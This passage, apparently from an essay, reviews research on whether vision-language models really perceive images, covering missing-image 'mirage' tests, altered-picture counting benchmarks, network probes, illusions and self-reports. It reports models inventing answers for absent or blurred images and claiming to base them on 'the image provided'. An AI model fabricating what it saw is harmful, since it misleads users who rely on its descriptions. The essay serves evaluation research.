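The models in that study are about a year old. Oamen, Osei and colleagues tested slightly newer ones with a subtler change in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (August 2026). They blurred a single label in a scientific chart, choosing labels that could not be worked out from the rest of the chart, and asked the models what it was. In one chart the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support". GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96 per cent of these cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71 per cent. The two models had described the undamaged charts about equally well, so accuracy on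 clear images does not show whether a model can detect missing information.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why models give mirage answers at all. In training, a model learns to predict the answer A from the question Q and the image V. If it ignores the image, its average error is higher by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

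where H measures uncertainty, and the right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If 99 dogs in 100 have four legs and the rest have three, an image can add only about 0.08 bits to a question about a dog's legs. For a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers, it can add a whole bit. Training therefore hardly penalises a model for ignoring pictures of dogs when it counts their legs. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so a model never learns to decline them.

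To test this, Ahmed and colleagues presented each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. An earlier test of this sort, *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), included a prompt that told models to answer directly without explanation, which left them little room to object. Ahmed and colleagues did not count an answer as a mirage if it noted the problem or described what the wrong image really showed. Ten open models still gave mirage answers to between 45 and 88 per cent of the black and wrong images. After training on such images, with refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to between 3 and 18 per cent. However, the trained models sometimes refused valid images. One model, trained four times from different random starting points, refused between 3.5 and 25 per cent of them.

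Refusing a black image is weak evidence of perception, since a light meter can detect one. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as an X-ray of somebody else's chest. A model has to use the details of such an image to notice that it is the wrong one.

### Changing what the picture shows

A model could detect every missing image and still describe the images it does receive mainly from expectation. Altered pictures of familiar things, such as the five-legged dog, can reveal this because the picture and the expectation support different answers.

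Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used image generators to make realistic pictures of 91 animals and then add a leg to each. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other patterns. All five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were right about every unaltered picture, but they counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2 per cent of the time. The models averaged 17 per cent across all the altered pictures, and about three-quarters of their answers fitted the unaltered version, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that now had four. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference. Removing the background helped much more, raising the average to 38 per cent, perhaps because it made the subject less familiar.

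The effect varies with the subject of the question. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93 per cent of unaltered pictures but only 15 per cent of altered ones, where nearly all its other answers gave the expected count. It was right on 85 per cent of altered industrial images. This is a good reason to assess pattern completion separately for each property.

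*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind and includes more recent models. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each pairing a normal picture with an altered one, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 per cent. In 77 per cent of all errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count, which is hard to explain by poor counting alone.

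Models missed removals more often than additions. When an animal was missing a leg, they gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when something had been added. Unlike an extra leg, a missing one adds nothing to the image that could contradict the expected number.

People were right about 97.5 per cent of the altered pictures. That figure slightly overstates how well individuals do, because it is based on the majority vote of 25 people who each saw the picture for a few seconds. Vo and colleagues found that individuals under time pressure scored between about 45 and 96 per cent. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test, although switching it on for four models improved their accuracy by only about 4 points.

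Misunderstanding the question explains only a small part of the models' errors. They might have taken "How many legs does this animal have?" to be about dogs in general, or dismissed a photograph of a five-legged dog as a probable fake. To check this, Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they could see. The average score rose to 53.8 per cent.

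The models were also doing much more than guessing. A model that always gave the usual count would score zero on the altered pictures, but these models were right about half the time. The pictures therefore influenced their answers, though by Bayes' rule, pictures this clear should have influenced them more.

A model could eventually pass this test by guessing too, if it learned that test pictures usually have one leg too many and added one to the usual number. Training on the task also has limited value. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two small models trained to count legs on simple drawings improved from zero to between 22 and 35 per cent on Vo and colleagues' animals, but hardly improved on other altered objects. A better test would use kinds of object that the model had not been trained on, and would mix normal pictures with ones where different numbers of parts had been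 added or removed. To pass, the model would have to give the actual number whether it was normal, higher or lower.

### Looking inside the network

When a model gives the wrong number of legs, it may have failed to register the extra leg, or it may have registered the leg without this affecting its answer. Vo and colleagues trained a probe that recovered the number of legs from the output of vision encoders with 95 per cent accuracy. So the information about the extra leg had reached the model. Similarly, small models failed to report a siren that their networks had registered.

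To test whether models use such evidence, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention that parts of the language model gave to the patches showing the counted legs or ears. In 14 open models, this raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.3 points on average. They conclude that the evidence was available but underused. But the gain is small, and they chose the best of twelve settings for each model. They also supplied the location of the parts to count, and finding those parts is a large part of the task.

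Tests with colour give clearer results. In 2025, Michal Golovanevsky and colleagues studied pictures of familiar things in unusual colours or sizes, such as a blue strawberry. In the networks' early layers, the likely answer was the usual colour or size, and in later layers it shifted towards what the picture showed. The researchers could switch more than 90 per cent of colour answers and about three-quarters of size answers from the usual value to the pictured one by adding suitable vectors to the networks' activity.

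In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that a model is ignoring an image it has received. They asked two open models each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if it agreed with the answer given without the image and used much the same words, and as genuine if the model had objected to the missing image. They then trained probes to predict the label from the network's activity, using cases where slight rewordings of a question about the same image had led to different labels.

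The simplest probes were at most 81 per cent accurate, where chance was 50, and a classifier given only the text of the answers did worse. Probes that compared the network's activity with and without the image reached 97 per cent on one benchmark. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it constructs something like a false image and answers from that. To tell which is more likely, they measured how much the wording of a question helps:

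log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | no question).

For one model, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, so the wording made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the wording made the right answer less probable, but the model still gave mirage-like answers. They infer that the model was probably relying on a false image for those questions.

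The two kinds of mirage resemble the two explanations of Anton syndrome, which are that the patient makes up a suitable sentence or that she receives false signals from her own visual system. But the evidence for false images is weak. A model that gets no help from the wording may just be guessing badly. The probes also found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder or the adapter, where one might expect to find some kind of image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction a hypothesis, because they did not alter the model's activity to see whether the answers changed.

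The most convincing internal evidence of perception would combine several of these findings. The network would have a state that varies with the number of legs in the picture, and changing that state would change the model's answer to match. The state should also disappear when the picture is removed. Without this last check, an experimenter might mistake knowledge of dogs, which the word "dog" can activate, for a response to the picture.

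### Constancies, illusions and aftereffects

Burge's constancies suggest a different way to vary the input. A picture could show a distant kettle and a nearby salt cellar that fill the same visual angle. A model that judges the kettle to be taller might be taking distance into account, or it might just know that kettles are taller than salt cellars. With plain blocks of arbitrary sizes, the model couldn't rely on that knowledge.

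The experimenter could then change only the distance cues, for instance by redrawing the floor tiles so that a block three metres away appears to be 1.5 metres away. A model with size constancy should judge the block to be half as tall as before. This mistake would be better evidence than a correct answer, because it would show that the model's estimate of height depends on its estimate of distance.

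Familiar objects cause the same difficulty with colour. In a well-known picture by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, strawberries under a blue-green tint look red to people, though the image contains no red pixels. A model that calls them red may be correcting for the tint as people do, or it may be guessing from the usual colour of strawberries. Patches of paint would be a fairer test because they have no usual colour.

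Yichi Zhang and colleagues included colour constancy in a 2023 test of five kinds of illusion. The models' answers matched people's poorly overall, though larger models came closer. Those models are now very old. More recently, Gemini 4 Carbon has drawn floor plans as well as people do, which suggests something like a constancy, since the model has to recognise the same door from several angles. The floor plans don't show whether it makes the errors that a constancy would cause.

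Illusions are useful because a system that falls for one is evidently not just reporting the facts. But the famous illusions and their explanations are all over the web, so Vo and colleagues showed models six of them in both original and modified versions. The original Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, has two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them, while the modified version makes the two circles actually unequal. All five models could name the illusions and give the textbook answers.

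The models were right about 78 per cent of the time on the originals and 24 per cent on the modified versions, because they mostly gave the textbook answer to both. Their overall score of 50.9 per cent was therefore not the result of random guessing, although it looks like it. In 2024 the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported similar mistakes with pictures that merely resembled illusions, such as an ordinary duck that models took for the ambiguous duck-rabbit. People who fall for the Ebbinghaus illusion make the opposite mistake, since they judge equal circles to be unequal.

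An illusion that nobody has written about is harder to fake. The character pairs that disturbed Claude's sense of line length are one example, though they concern text. A network with no language also can't repeat a textbook's description of an illusion. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained such a network to predict the next frame of videos filmed by someone moving about. They then gave it the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to people to turn. The network's predictions contained a similar rotation, which did not appear with a control picture that looks still to people.

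Testing for adaptation, Block's favourite mark of perception, would require a model to process a long stretch of input. An experimenter could show it a minute of video of falling water, then a still picture of rocks, and ask whether anything is moving. If the model reported upward motion, it might be drawing on text it had read about the waterfall illusion. The report would be stronger evidence of perception if the model reported motion only in the part of the frame where the water had been, and if the effect grew with the length of the video.

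A deployed model's weights don't change, but earlier frames in the context could still produce such an effect. Developers could also build it in. In 2020 Kasper Vinken and colleagues gave the units of an image-recognition network something like fatigue, so that a recently active unit responded less. The network then showed aftereffects similar to people's. This makes adaptation weaker evidence of perception in a machine than in an animal. A lack of adaptation wouldn't rule out perception in a model either, just as it doesn't in Block's slow robot.

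### Why "I see" proves little

Models in the Mirage study wrote "Based on the image provided" when they had received no image. In the text they learned from, people who describe pictures usually have the pictures in front of them, so the models produce the phrase along with a description even when there is no picture. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it can see is no more reliable than its claim that it can.

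Self-reports could still count as evidence if they varied with the input. Suppose a model says it has received an image in 95 per cent of trials with an image and 90 per cent of trials without one. Its sensitivity, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, is only about 0.36, because it says "yes" in nearly every trial. If it said "yes" in only 5 per cent of the trials without an image, d′ would be about 3.3, and its reports would be informative. They would show that it can tell whether an image is present, but not that it perceives what the image shows. On blurred labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's admissions were informative in this way far more often than GPT-5.2's.

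| Test | What a pass rules out | How a guesser could still pass | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Answers that come from the question alone | By detecting that no image is there | Asadi and colleagues: mirage answers above 60% on average; 70–80% of benchmark accuracy kept, before allowing for chance |
| Blur a detail or substitute a wrong image | Detecting only whether there is an image | By refusing too often | Oamen and colleagues: GPT-5.2 made up 96% of blurred labels. Ahmed and colleagues: 45–88% mirage answers, 3–18% after training |
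| Alter a familiar thing | Relying on what such things usually look like | By learning how test images tend to differ from normal ones | Alzahrani and colleagues: 91.6% on normal images, 49.5% on altered ones |
| Probe the network | The possibility that the evidence never registered | The network may hold the information without using it | Vo and colleagues: leg number recoverable with 95% accuracy. Ben-Levi and colleagues: mirage-like answers partly predictable from activity |
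| Change the network's activity | Information that plays no part in the answer | The activity may reflect knowledge and not the image | Alzahrani and colleagues: 3.3 points gained; larger effects for colour and size |
| Vary distance or lighting | Responding only to visual angle or pixel colour | By knowing the usual size or colour of the object | Weak match with people in 2023; few direct tests of recent models |
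| Original and reversed illusions | Reciting the textbook answer | By measuring the image with software | Vo and colleagues: about 78% on originals, 24% on reversed versions |
| Adaptation | Treating each image separately | By describing a known aftereffect, or through built-in fatigue | Shown in a specially built image network; untested in the chatbots discussed here |
| Self-report | Very little, unless reports vary with the input | By using the usual phrases | Models referred to "the image provided" when there was none |
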